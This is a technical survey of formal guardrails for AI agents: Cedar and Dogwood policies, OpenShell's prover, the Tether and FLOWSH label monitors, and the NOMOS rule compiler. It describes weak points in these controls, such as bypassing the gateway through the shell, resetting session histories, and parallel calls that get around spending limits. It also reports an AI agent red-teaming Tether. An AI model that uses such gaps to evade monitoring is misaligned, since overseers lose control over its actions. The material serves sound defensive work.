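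When the agent requests a list of available tools, the gateway also hides those that the policy would forbid in every case. Cedar finds them by partial evaluation, which fills in the facts already known and simplifies the rest of the policy. For example, if only Platinum customers can get a bulk discount and the current customer has Gold status, the policy forbids the discount whatever the order contains, so the gateway can leave the discount tool off the list. For a Platinum customer, the decision depends on the order, so the tool stays on the list. If an agent guesses the name of a hidden tool and calls it, the gateway still checks the call and denies it.

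Before the gateway accepts a set of policies, the solver searches it for likely mistakes. One of AWS's example policies can never permit a refund because it requires the customer's status to be both Gold and Platinum, when its author meant "or". In another example, one policy permits refunds under 100 dollars for Gold customers, while a second forbids refunds under 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum customers. Each looks reasonable by itself, but together they block every refund that the first was meant to allow. These checks are also useful when language models draft the policies, as in AWS Greenlight, a service described in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

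The policies apply only to calls that pass through the gateway. If the agent can also run shell commands or reach the refund system directly, they do not restrict what it does there.

### Facts the model cannot alter, and facts it writes

In AgentCore, a customer's status comes from a signed token tied to the user's login. The language model cannot forge the signature, so nothing it writes can change a customer's status from Gold to Platinum. The model does write the order quantity, product types and refund amount as arguments of the tool call, but AWS points out that a policy can still restrict these arguments to permitted values.

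How well a Cedar policy limits harm depends on what the tool does with the argument that Cedar checks. If the model requests a refund of 400 dollars, the tool pays 400 dollars. A policy that limits refunds to less than 500 dollars therefore works even if the model made the number up, because the tool pays the same amount that Cedar checked.

Other arguments describe something that already exists. Another of AWS's example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it reads from the tool call. If the model hallucinates a recent date, the rule won't block a refund on an old order. The limited-edition exception has the same weakness, since the model can leave "limited edition" out of the list of product types. In both cases Cedar evaluates the policy correctly on false information, like a flight monitor that relies on TaxiNet's estimate of the aircraft's position.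 The gateway or the tool can fix this by looking up the date and the product types in the shop's own records.

Engineers writing a policy for an agent should therefore check who supplied each fact the policy uses. The solver cannot determine this, because it lets the order date take any value and proves what the policy does in each case.

### Why NVIDIA chose Cedar for OpenShell

OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents. According to NVIDIA, each sandbox has a supervisor outside the agent's workload that checks outgoing requests against a policy. For some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can let an agent read through an interface but not write through it. It also keeps the real passwords and keys, and inserts them into a request only after the request passes the checks.

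Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, announced in November that OpenShell was adopting Cedar for three reasons: comparing Cedar policies is decidable, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies, whose decisions depend on the order or timing of events. The case for Cedar as an open standard had become stronger that January, when it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects used by many companies. InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* (2026) describes the aim as a standard that does not depend on one vendor.

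Decidable comparison is useful for agents that run for a long time, because their permissions change along the way. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces OpenShell's policy prover, which uses an SMT solver to reason about such changes. One of its basic tools is the containment query. In general, policy A is contained in policy B if B allows every request that A allows. The solver tests this by searching for an exception:

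```
find a request that A allows and B does not
```

Suppose a company sets a policy, B, that lets an agent read any of its code repositories but write only to one called `website`. The agent starts with access to `website` alone and later asks to read a second repository, which would change its policy to A. The solver finds no request that A allows and B does not, so the addition stays within the company's limit and nobody needs to review it by hand. If the agent asks for full access to the second repository instead, the solver finds a request that A allows and B does not, such as deleting a file there, and a person can review that request.

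A containment proof covers every request the two policies can describe, including ones no tester would think of. It relies on B being a sensible limit and the supervisor enforcing A correctly.

An early version of the prover, which Watson (2026) submitted in March in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, concentrated on whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write somewhere despite a policy intended to be read-only. These questions need separate answers because a read request can carry data out. An agent that may only read web pages can still request an address that contains a stolen password, and whoever runs the server will find the password in its logs.

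### One request at a time

Cedar evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. If a policy permits refunds under 500 dollars, Cedar will correctly allow an agent to issue ten refunds of 499 dollars, for a total of 4,990 dollars. A Cedar policy by itself also cannot express Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file.

An application can partly make up for this by supplying a summary of the past as another fact:

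```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.paidToday + context.amount <= 1000 };
```

Cedar checks the sum, but another program has to maintain `paidToday`, and that program becomes part of the trusted base. If two refunds of 300 dollars arrive together when the total is 600, the program may pass Cedar 600 for both. Cedar then allows both, and the total reaches 1,200 dollars. The proof that no single approved refund exceeds the limit is still valid, because it only concerns the total that Cedar received. AWS has introduced Dogwood to make the history part of the authorization system. *AWS Dogwood* (McDaniel, 2026) describes it as stateful authorization for AI agents.

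## Rules that remember what an agent did earlier

Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in the summer of 2026, extends Cedar with conditions about earlier tool calls. Many of the limits companies want for agents concern a sequence of actions rather than any single request. A broker may want someone to approve each sale before the agent makes it. A shop may want to cap the total an agent refunds in a day. A law firm may want an agent to stop contacting outsiders once it has read a confidential file, much like Schneider's rule against sending after reading.

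Cedar can enforce rules about what an agent did earlier if the application supplies a summary of the past, such as `paidToday`, but each application then needs its own code to maintain it. In Dogwood, the policy describes the summary, and the policy engine (the program that evaluates policies) computes it. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so companies don't have to rewrite their existing rules. AgentCore supports Dogwood.

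### From a list of events to one field

AgentCore groups an agent's tool calls into sessions and keeps a list of events for each session. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a call can produce three kinds of event:

- A `request` event contains the call's arguments. The history already includes this event when the engine decides the call.
- A `response` event means that the tool returned successfully. It also contains the tool's results.
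- An `error` event means that a policy denied the call or the tool failed.

A temporal condition asks a question about this list, such as whether the approval tool returned "yes" in the past hour. Dogwood translates the condition into a field in the request's context, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains. The interpreter fills in the field from the event history, and Cedar then makes its decision. In effect, Cedar receives something like this:

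```
context.approvedInLastHour = true
```

Cedar treats the field like any other fact, and its usual rules for permit and forbid policies still apply.

The conditions use part of metric first-order temporal logic. Temporal logic adds words such as "earlier" and "since" to ordinary logic. "Metric" means that these words can have time limits, as in "within the past hour". "First-order" means that a formula can refer to values inside the events, such as requiring that an earlier approval was for the same stock. Dogwood's operators refer only to the past, unlike those in some of R2U2's formulas for flight monitors, so the gateway can decide each request immediately.

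Dogwood can test whether something happened within a period, count how often it happened, or add up amounts. The open-source language can also count distinct values, which is useful for a rule that requires approvals from two different people. AgentCore's documentation lists only counts and sums of events, and AWS warns that a count does not guarantee that the events came from different callers.

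### A share sale that needs approval

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example for an agent that sells shares. With shortened names, the policy is:

```
1  permit (principal, action == "SellShares", resource)
2  when temporal {
3    formerly within 1h "ApproveSale"::response {
4      eventResource:    resource,
5      input.stock:      context.input.stock,
6      input.shares:     context.input.shares,
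7      output.approved:  true
8    }
9  };
```

Line 1 is ordinary Cedar and applies the policy to requests to sell shares. Line 3 searches the session for a completed call to the approval tool in the past hour. Line 4 requires the earlier call to have the same resource as the current one. Lines 5 and 6 compare values from the earlier event, on the left, with values from the current request, on the right, so the approval must be for the same stock and the same number of shares. Line 7 is necessary because the tool also produces a `response` event when it runs successfully but refuses approval.

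The approval tool also needs its own permit policy. Without one, the gateway denies every approval request and records it as an `error`, so line 3 never matches and the agent can't sell anything.

Suppose the tool approves a sale of 100 Acme shares at 10:00:

| Time | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Sell 100 Acme shares | allow | The approval matches |
| 10:10 | Sell 150 Acme shares | deny | The approval was for 100 |
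| 10:30 | Sell another 100 Acme shares | allow | The approval is less than an hour old |
| 11:05 | Sell another 100 Acme shares | deny | The approval is too old |

The broker probably did not intend to allow the 10:30 sale. The policy checks that an approval exists but not whether the agent has already used it. AWS has a separate pattern for single-use approvals, which requires that no sale has been completed since the latest approval:

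```
not "SellShares"::response
since within 1h "ApproveSale"::response
```

Temporal conditions can also check some of the values a language model puts in its tool calls. In another of AWS's examples, an agent may transfer money only to an account number that a balance lookup returned in the past hour, so it cannot use a number it has made up. But the agent chooses which customer to look up, so an attacker who is also a customer could manipulate it into looking up the attacker's account first. A transfer to that account would then satisfy the rule.

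### Three transfers at once

Agents often send several tool calls in parallel, so a rule that works when calls arrive one at a time can fail. InfoQ retells an example from AWS's announcement, in which an agent with a $5,000 limit requests three transfers of $2,000 before any has gone through.

Suppose the policy adds the current amount to the earlier transfers and forbids any transfer that would bring the total above the limit. If it finds the earlier transfers by their `response` events, it finds none, because the bank has not completed any. If it uses `request` events, it finds them all:

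| Transfer | Total using responses | Decision | Total using requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $2,000 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second $2,000 | $2,000 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third $2,000 | $2,000 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

The first version pays out $6,000 and the second $4,000, though they differ by only one word. A tester who waits for each transfer to finish before sending the next won't find the error. By the third request, the first two transfers have produced responses, so both versions calculate a total of $6,000 and deny the request.

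Counting requests rather than completed transfers can make the rule too strict. If the gateway allows a transfer but the bank then rejects it, the request still counts towards the limit although no money has moved. For a spending limit, being too strict is usually better than being too lenient.

Some other rules fail if they match requests. Suppose an operator forbids a transfer if the history contains another from the past minute. The history already includes the current request, so a rule that matches `request` events would match that request and block every transfer. AWS therefore matches `response` events instead.

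The pattern for single-use approvals also matches responses, which leaves a gap like the one in the transfer example. If the agent sends two sales together, neither has been completed when the engine checks them, so both can use the same approval. AWS advises developers to wait for one call to finish before sending another that depends on it, which works if the agent cooperates. For a stricter limit, an operator could add a policy that counts sale requests and forbids a second one within a minute. This works if sales finish in less than a minute.

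The law firm's rule should match the request to read the file rather than the response, because AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes. Before it is recorded, the agent may have the file's contents and could send an email. Matching the request blocks emails from the moment the agent asks for the file. This also blocks harmless emails, such as one that confirms a meeting time, which a rule based on labels that follow the data could allow. AgentCore's time windows are limited to 24 hours, so the agent can send emails again a day later, whereas Schneider's monitor never lifts its restriction.

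### What Cedar's solver can no longer answer

In an ordinary Cedar policy, the solver can find mistakes such as a rule that never permits a refund. But Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, according to InfoQ, so a set of policies that uses them cannot be formally analysed for similar mistakes, such as a rule that accidentally blocks every transfer.

It is easy to evaluate a temporal condition on one history, because the engine only has to search a finite list. A solver has to reason about every possible history. Suppose the broker extends the approval window from one hour to two. The new policy allows everything the old one did, since an approval from the past hour is also an approval from the past two hours. But after Dogwood's translation, Cedar has only two separate fields:

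```
old:  context.approvedInLastHour
new:  context.approvedInLastTwoHours
```

Unless the solver is given the relation between these fields, it has to check the case where the first is true and the second is false. No history can produce this combination, but the solver would still report that the new policy blocks some sales that the old one allowed, so Cedar's analysis would no longer be exact.

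To avoid such false alarms, the solver would have to reason about the events themselves. No algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order temporal logic, whether some history satisfies it. Dogwood uses only part of this logic, so an exact method might exist for that part, but AWS did not release one with the language.

AWS says it created Dogwood as a separate language because, if Cedar itself had temporal conditions, people could no longer assume that a valid Cedar policy can be analysed. With two languages, a company can keep most of its rules in Cedar and use Dogwood only for rules that depend on what an agent did earlier. Analysis matters here because AWS had argued that controlling agents with policies works at scale only if people can reason about the policies more easily than about the agent's behaviour.

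Temporal conditions also make the time per decision harder to predict, because evaluation can take longer as the event log grows. AgentCore limits the work with quotas. According to AWS, a policy engine can have at most 25 temporal policies, each with up to three operators and time windows of up to 24 hours. If each operator goes through a log of 10,000 events once, the maximum of 75 operators requires 750,000 event checks per decision.

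These quotas do not limit how many events an agent can produce in 24 hours, so the bound depends on how busy the session is. RTLola avoids this difficulty by storing summaries instead of every reading. AgentCore reports how many milliseconds each temporal evaluation took. This helps operators notice a slow policy but does not guarantee a maximum evaluation time.

Operators can also run a temporal policy in a log-only mode, which records its decisions without enforcing them. They would quickly find the rule that blocks every transfer, but they would find the error with three parallel transfers only if an agent sent three in parallel during the trial.

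### Signs that the analysis is returning

AWS may have restored part of the analysis with Greenlight, the service that checks policies drafted by language models. AWS announced a preview on 1 December (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson describes a solver that searches every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. He says the rules can depend on what has already happened in a task.

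Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Greenlight also identifies combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. For example, permission to read customer records and permission to send email could be harmless separately but dangerous together.

This is close to the analysis that Dogwood lacked at its release. But neither CBINEWS nor Pogorelec mentions Dogwood, so it is unclear whether Greenlight can analyse every Dogwood policy or only more limited rules. Greenlight's answers also seem less complete than those of Cedar's solver, since Dickson notes that some checks end without a conclusion.

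The proofs also depend on tools correctly reporting what they did. If an identity check mistakenly returns "verified", an agent can satisfy a rule that requires a verified customer. A rule written for one spelling of a value also does not apply to other spellings. Greenlight's check of an agent's permissions covers only the gateway and the running agent that the operator specifies, so it does not rule out that the agent can reach a different gateway.

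NVIDIA will have to make a similar choice between rules that remember an agent's earlier actions and rules that are easier to analyze. Raman lists both temporal policies and a prover among OpenShell's coming features.

### What the history leaves out

A temporal policy can use only events from the current session. The calling application chooses the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. AWS therefore warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a caller who can choose the identifier.

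When the history is empty, a policy that permits a sale only after an approval will deny the sale, because the history contains no approval, but a policy that forbids emails after the agent has read a file will allow them, because there is no record of the reading. The spending counted toward a limit also restarts from zero. An agent also gets an empty history after an operator adds or changes a temporal policy, because AgentCore then ends the open sessions and the agent has to start a new one.

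Ordinary code outside the model's control should therefore choose the identifier and keep it for the whole task. If a company wants to limit its agents' combined payments, it has to maintain the total somewhere else, such as in the payment system.

The history can also miss events within a task. If the agent reads a file with a shell command that bypasses the gateway, the rule against later emails never takes effect. AWS notes that sessions do not carry over between AWS accounts or regions. Any software that relays requests has to forward the token that links the agent's actions to its session.

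The open-source interpreter is meant for trying out the language, not for production use. A company that builds its own system around Dogwood needs a reliable event log, and InfoQ summarises the requirements in the project's repository:

- The timestamps must be trustworthy. A wrong clock could make an old approval look recent.
- The system must authenticate events, or someone could insert a false approval.
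- The names of actions and fields must stay the same. If a developer renames the tool that reads files, a rule that uses the old name will miss later readings.
- The storage must survive a crash, which could otherwise erase a running total.
- Each customer's history must stay separate from every other customer's.
- The company needs a rule for how long to keep events, because they can contain sensitive data. If it deletes them before a policy's time window ends, the policy may give the wrong answer.

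The log is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the code that writes to it.

AWS also plans to add liveness properties and time windows tied to the clock, such as a calendar day. A gateway that can only allow or block calls cannot enforce liveness properties by itself.

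## Rules over what an agent's commands actually do

Coding agents do much of their work in a shell, the program that runs typed commands. A guard can tell little from the text of a command such as `python report.py`, because the script may read any file, start other programs or send data over the network. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that applies its rules to a command's effects instead of its text. The monitor runs each command where it can still undo the effects, describes them using a vocabulary of eleven actions, and then decides whether to keep them.

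### What the text of a command leaves open

In 2015, a bug in the updater for Steam, a platform for computer games, deleted users' files. The updater looked up its own folder, stored the name in a variable, and more than 340 lines later deleted everything in that folder:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

If the lookup failed, the variable was empty, and the same line deleted every file the user had permission to delete.

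*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes SaSh, a tool that finds such bugs before a script runs by simulating it for many possible values at once. It found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. A tool that warned of every possible danger would flag nearly every script, so SaSh avoids false alarms by assuming that most commands succeed and that the script runs under favourable conditions. These assumptions suit a search for accidental bugs, but a guard cannot rely on them when the agent may be following an attacker's instructions.

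By Rice's theorem, no checker can correctly decide, for every script, whether that script will ever send a given file. Restricting agents to a total language would be impractical because they need compilers, package managers and other existing programs written in ordinary languages.

Tether restricts the language that describes the effects of an agent's programs, but not the programs themselves. After a command has run, the monitor can use a simple program to go through a finite record of what the script did on that run, instead of analyzing everything the script might do.

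### From a command to eleven actions

Tether handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system. The command sees the normal files, but its changes go into the layer and leave the originals untouched.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls. A proxy holds every outgoing network request, because nobody can take data back once another machine has received it.
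3. An inference program translates this record into a sequence of abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one".
4. The policy checks the actions. If it allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

For a network request, the policy has to decide while the command is still running, using the actions inferred so far.

The disposable layer builds on Try, a tool that shows a user what a command changed and offers to discard the changes. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed Try to handle accidents and put deliberately hostile programs out of scope. Tether is meant to withstand hostile programs, so it needs separate evidence that it can.

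Seccomp filters see system calls too, but as *ContractWarden* (2026) points out, they do not automatically express a rule that follows data from a file through intermediate objects. Tether's abstract actions are designed for such rules:

| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| Data reach the language model | `read`, `recvNet` |
| The agent changes files | `write`, `create`, `delete` |
| Data move without reaching the model | `copy`, `concatenate`, `downloadNet` |
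| Data leave over the network | `sendNet`, `uploadNet` |
| The agent gains administrator rights | `escalatePrivilege` |

The inference program classifies a change to a file's contents by how many files the program making the change has read. The action is a `write` if that program has read no files, a `copy` if it has read one, and a `concatenate` if it has read several. If a program prints to the screen, Tether counts every file the program has read as read by the agent, since the output goes back to the language model.

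If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes today's date into `b.txt`, Tether records a copy from `a.txt` to `b.txt`, although no data moved between them. No method can always reconstruct from system calls which data influenced which, so Tether records too many connections rather than too few. This causes some false alarms, just as a sound checker rejects some safe programs.

### Labels that follow the data

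Tether gives every file and network address a label. For confidentiality, the policy in the evaluation uses four levels:

```
Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret
```

When data from two sources mix, the result gets the lowest label that is at least as high as both of their labels, which is called the join. The join of Internal and Sensitive is Sensitive. A second scale records whether the data come from a trusted source, with Trusted below Untrusted, so a complete label is a pair. Neither (Sensitive, Trusted) nor (Public, Untrusted) is higher than the other, but they still have a join, (Sensitive, Untrusted).

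An ordered set is a lattice if any two of its elements have a lowest element above both, called their join, and a highest element below both. Dorothy Denning proposed lattices for tracking information in 1976, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists several recent systems that apply labels to AI agents. The levels don't have to follow a single ranking from low to high. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a similar project that began at Microsoft, uses sets of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document and Bob, Cem and Dana another, only Bob and Cem may read a text based on both.

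Tether also keeps a label for the model's context, meaning everything the language model has seen so far. Slightly simplified, three of the actions change the labels like this:

```
read f:        context  = join(context, label[f])
write f:       label[f] = join(label[f], context)
copy f to g:   label[g] = label[f]
```

A copy replaces the label of `g` because it replaces the contents. If a program only adds to `g`, the old contents remain, so Tether treats the action as a `concatenate` and includes the old label in the join.

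The copy rule does not change the context's label, because the agent can move a file without its contents reaching the model. This helps with a problem that *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls label explosion. Nobody can yet determine which of a language model's inputs influenced a given output, so the output has to carry the labels of every input. Eventually everything has the most restrictive label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Tether delays this as long as the agent only moves sensitive files. Once the model reads one, its context stays sensitive, because none of the eleven actions lowers the context's label.

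### The same upload, allowed and then denied

In the main example that Sistla and colleagues use, a company's inventory is in `servers.csv`, which has the label Sensitive. The agent may read it for local checks and may upload status reports to an outside site, but the inventory must not leave the machine. All other files start as Public. The central rule, in simplified notation, is:

```
on uploadNet(src, dest)
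if label[src] <= Public
then allow else deny
```

The agent then runs three commands:

| Step | Command | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` | Public | allow |
| 2 | Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | allow |
| 3 | Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | deny |

Steps 1 and 3 are identical commands and produce the same abstract action, so only the label differs. Tether allows step 2 because a copy within the machine reveals nothing to outsiders.

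If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, each copy passes the label on, and the same rule denies the upload. A report that the agent copied from a public template stays Public, so the agent can still send it.

With event-history rules like Dogwood's, a policy needs a separate pattern for each chain of copies. Three kinds of copying action and chains of up to three steps require 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns. A single rule against uploading anything written after the inventory was read would replace them all, but it would also block the harmless report.

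Labels have to last as long as the files they describe. Tether stores them in the monitor, and Kim and colleagues note that the Tether paper does not explain how they survive a restart. FLOWSH stores each label with its file, so the label is still there when a new session begins.

### Which parts are certain to stop

Tether's policy language is deliberately small. A rule's condition can compare labels, test whether a path or address is on a list, and combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not", but it cannot contain a loop. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. A policy can also require another policy, in which case both must allow the action.

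A policy may refer only to policies declared before it, so references cannot form a circle. Sistla and colleagues conclude that policy evaluation always terminates. The argument is the same as for the packet filter, except that references here go backward through a finite list of policies. The policy used in their experiments has 24 rules in four separate parts, so each action needs at most 24 rule checks.

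Termination alone would not guarantee such a low number. If every policy required the two declared before it, and the evaluator re-evaluated each one whenever another policy referred to it, the thirtieth policy would need about two million evaluations. Real policies are unlikely to look like this, but a designer who wants to guarantee a time limit has to restrict the references further or store the results.

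The agent's command may run forever, whatever the policy language guarantees, so Tether needs a time limit for the part that runs and traces commands. When a run reached the limit in the evaluation, the researchers counted it as allowed.

### What Lean adds

Sistla and colleagues built Tether's policy language inside Lean, so a policy is also a Lean definition. Tether's prototype has only the Lean version, which serves as both the specification for proofs and the monitor that makes decisions. Cedar, by contrast, pairs its Lean model with a separate Rust program.

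During a run, Lean executes this definition as any programming language would, and proves nothing about the individual command. Users must therefore trust Lean's compiler and runtime as well as its proof checker. The researchers suggest writing a second, faster version in a language such as Rust and testing it against the first. That would bring back the gap between the proved model and the program that people use.

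Some of the theorems, such as those about denials and rule order, resemble Cedar's. Two others are that no other rule can bypass a required policy and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

More unusual are the theorems about whole sequences of actions. Take these two rules:

```
on read(src)
if label[src] <= Sensitive then allow else deny

on recvNet(src)
if label[src] <= Sensitive then allow else deny
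```

The claim is that if the label of the model's context starts at Sensitive or below, it never becomes Secret. Only `read` and `recvNet` can change that label. The policy allows them only for data labelled Sensitive or below, and the join of two such labels is also Sensitive or below. So if the context's label is Sensitive or below before an allowed action, it still is afterwards. By induction, this holds after any finite number of actions, with no time window like Dogwood's 24 hours.

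The researchers proved seven properties of this kind for their 24-rule policy, including that secret data never reach another organisation's computer and that the agent cannot gain administrator rights once the model has seen sensitive or untrusted data. For some of the properties, they defined the path of the data separately from the labels, so if a label rule missed a copy, the proof could fail instead of relying on the wrong label.

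A language model writes the proofs or looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the property, and Lean checks the result. This search can end without an answer, whereas Cedar's solver works with a decidable logic. But the search handles rules that depend on earlier actions, and AWS released no analysis for such rules with Dogwood.

All these theorems are about abstract actions, so they apply to a real machine only if the inference program describes the machine's commands correctly. Sistla and colleagues have not proved that it does. They tested it by generating sequences of file operations, carrying them out through randomly chosen commands, and comparing the inferred labels and decisions with the known correct ones. They also had an AI agent try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers fixed the faults it revealed.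 These tests are evidence that the inference program is correct, as random testing is for Cedar's Rust code, though ten tasks is a small sample.

### The evaluation and what it left out

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two collections. MonitoringBenchHonest covers 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena covers more than 340 software tasks in ten environments that imitate companies' live systems. In benign runs, the agent carries out an ordinary programming or administration task, and in harmful runs it also has a harmful side task.

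| Collection | Harmful runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files and seven from requests to undeclared addresses. The researchers regard these 57 denials as correct, and a company might well agree. The other 17 came from broad searches that opened sensitive files among many others. Tether treated these files as read by the agent and blocked its later actions.

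The researchers had tested the rules on benchmark runs and loosened those that blocked too much, so a policy facing unfamiliar tasks would probably raise more false alarms. They set each task's labels and permitted addresses using only the description of the ordinary task, so they did not tailor these settings to the harmful one. The runs were recordings, so the agent could not react to a denial.

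Blocking even 4.7% of harmless runs, the average over both collections, matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, Tether would block that run and about 47 harmless ones.

The researchers compared Tether with the auto mode of Claude Code, in which a language model reviews commands before they run. They tried it with its default rules and again with Tether's policy added to its instructions:

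| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Benign runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 | 155 |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 | 55 |

The language model did better on LinuxArena than overall. With the policy, it missed two of the 145 harmful runs there and blocked 23 benign ones, a third as many as Tether blocked. But it could give different verdicts on the same run, which makes its errors harder to find and fix.

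This comparison favours Tether because it uses only runs that Sistla and colleagues call in scope. They first excluded runs that needed outside services they could not imitate, and runs they could not replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether could record and describe it. This leaves out database work, processes that continue in the background after a command ends, and harm that depends on the meaning of what the agent writes, such as a malicious change to code it has permission to edit.

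The paper reports these exclusions as percentages and does not give the number of runs. The percentages appear to be shares of the replayable runs outside the main test. In MonitoringBenchHonest, 28.2% required a judgement about content, which no rule about data flow can make, as did 22.1% in LinuxArena. A stricter policy that forbids databases and background processes could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, but it would presumably stop many benign runs too, because ordinary software work often needs both. Without the number of runs, nobody can calculate what share of all the harmful runs Tether would have blocked. The 100% applies to effects that Tether's eleven actions can describe.

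### The price of cautious labels

Tether's tracer slows commands down considerably, and its developers suggest replacing it with one based on eBPF. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, show that even the label checks can run there. Their compiler turns rules into tables of fixed size for an eBPF program, which accepts at most 128 rules. Each label is one bit of a 64-bit number, so joining two sets of labels takes a single "or" operation:

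```
file's labels       0101
process's labels    0010
after reading       0111
```

The Linux verifier can easily check this kind of program. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of replayed agent work and up to 8.4% when building the Linux kernel.

FLOWSH's labels are imprecise however fast its checks run, because it joins the labels of everything a command has read into one label for the whole command, whether or not each input influenced the result. If the policy forbids an effect, FLOWSH asks a person for approval. These requests should be rare, because people stop paying attention when they are asked too often. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

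FLOWSH was tested on 17 office and research tasks, three times each. With a simulated approver who always decided correctly, the agent completed 45 of the 51 runs and needed 1.2 approvals per completed run. With a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe, the agent completed 49 runs but needed 6.7 approvals per completed run.

When there was nobody to ask, FLOWSH blocked every attack in 40 test runs, but the agent completed only 30 of the 51 ordinary runs. The 21 it didn't complete all involved both untrusted and confidential data, as when comparing a private project with papers from the web. It completed six other runs of that kind, all 18 that used only trusted data, and all six that combined untrusted data with public data.

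## Guard rules that language models write from company policies

Most companies already have the kind of rules that Cedar, Dogwood and Tether apply, but in prose, in refund policies, security standards and staff handbooks. A language model can quickly translate this prose into formal rules. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the author for any property that a checker can verify. A checker for translated rules has only the rules and a description of the agent's tools, so it cannot verify that a rule means the same as the sentence it came from, whereas the proof checker in the Linux kernel has the exact formula that a proof must establish.

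In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) present a compiler that turns a written policy into guard code, and they count the defects it finds in the process. They tested it on τ²-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's written policy, and changes a database of bookings or orders. The database must end up in the correct state. Without a guard, an agent built on a 26-billion-parameter model violated an airline's policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed the database, even though the policy was in its prompt.

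### One sentence of an airline's policy

NOMOS works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. Ordinary code splits the written policy into clauses.
2. The model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Static checks repair or reject candidates that cannot work, and a vote removes those that most of the five attempts did not produce.
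4. Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The model chooses a condition from a list that people have prepared and names the tools to block when that condition holds, so it does not write any code. The list has 34 conditions for the benchmark's three domains. In an earlier version, the model could phrase rules freely, and some of those rules blocked exactly the case that the policy permitted. That error disappeared once the model could only write rules of the form "block when [condition]".

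From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the compiler produces this rule, shown here in simplified notation:

```
block   update_reservation_flights
when    the reservation's cabin is basic economy
source  "Basic economy flights cannot be modified"
```

The rule passes the static checks. Its condition is on the list, the tool exists and takes the reservation number that the condition needs, and no other rule for that tool contradicts it.

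Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it still blocks more than the sentence forbids. This is probably because the same tool also changes the cabin class, which the airline in this benchmark allows even for basic economy. The checks cannot detect this because they only compare names and do not refer back to the written policy.

### Rules that cannot work

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. But the agent can only authenticate customers by using two of those tools, which look up a customer by email address or by name and postcode, so the rule would have permanently blocked every retail conversation.

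A static check catches this error without interpreting the sentence. It uses a prepared table of the tools that can satisfy each condition. If a rule blocks a tool that could satisfy the rule's own condition, the check removes that tool from the rule. The other retail tools stay blocked until the customer has been identified, as the policy requires.

Most candidates were duplicates from the five attempts, but many others were defective:

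| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected because they could not work | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected because too few attempts agreed | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with a duplicate | 42 | 45 |
| Final rules | 10 | 5 |

Of the 24 rejected airline candidate rules, eleven applied to all tools and could not be narrowed, eight depended on an argument that the tool does not take, and five depended on a condition that no tool in the airline's system could satisfy. The checks also repaired five candidates in each domain. In the airline domain, for example, they stopped rules from requiring the customer's confirmation before the agent looked up a flight.

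A stronger language model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication before the agent could use any of the 14 airline tools. The airline has no authentication tool, so the rule would have stopped the agent from doing anything. The gate, NOMOS's guard program, repeats most of the checks whenever it loads a file of rules, and it removed this rule.

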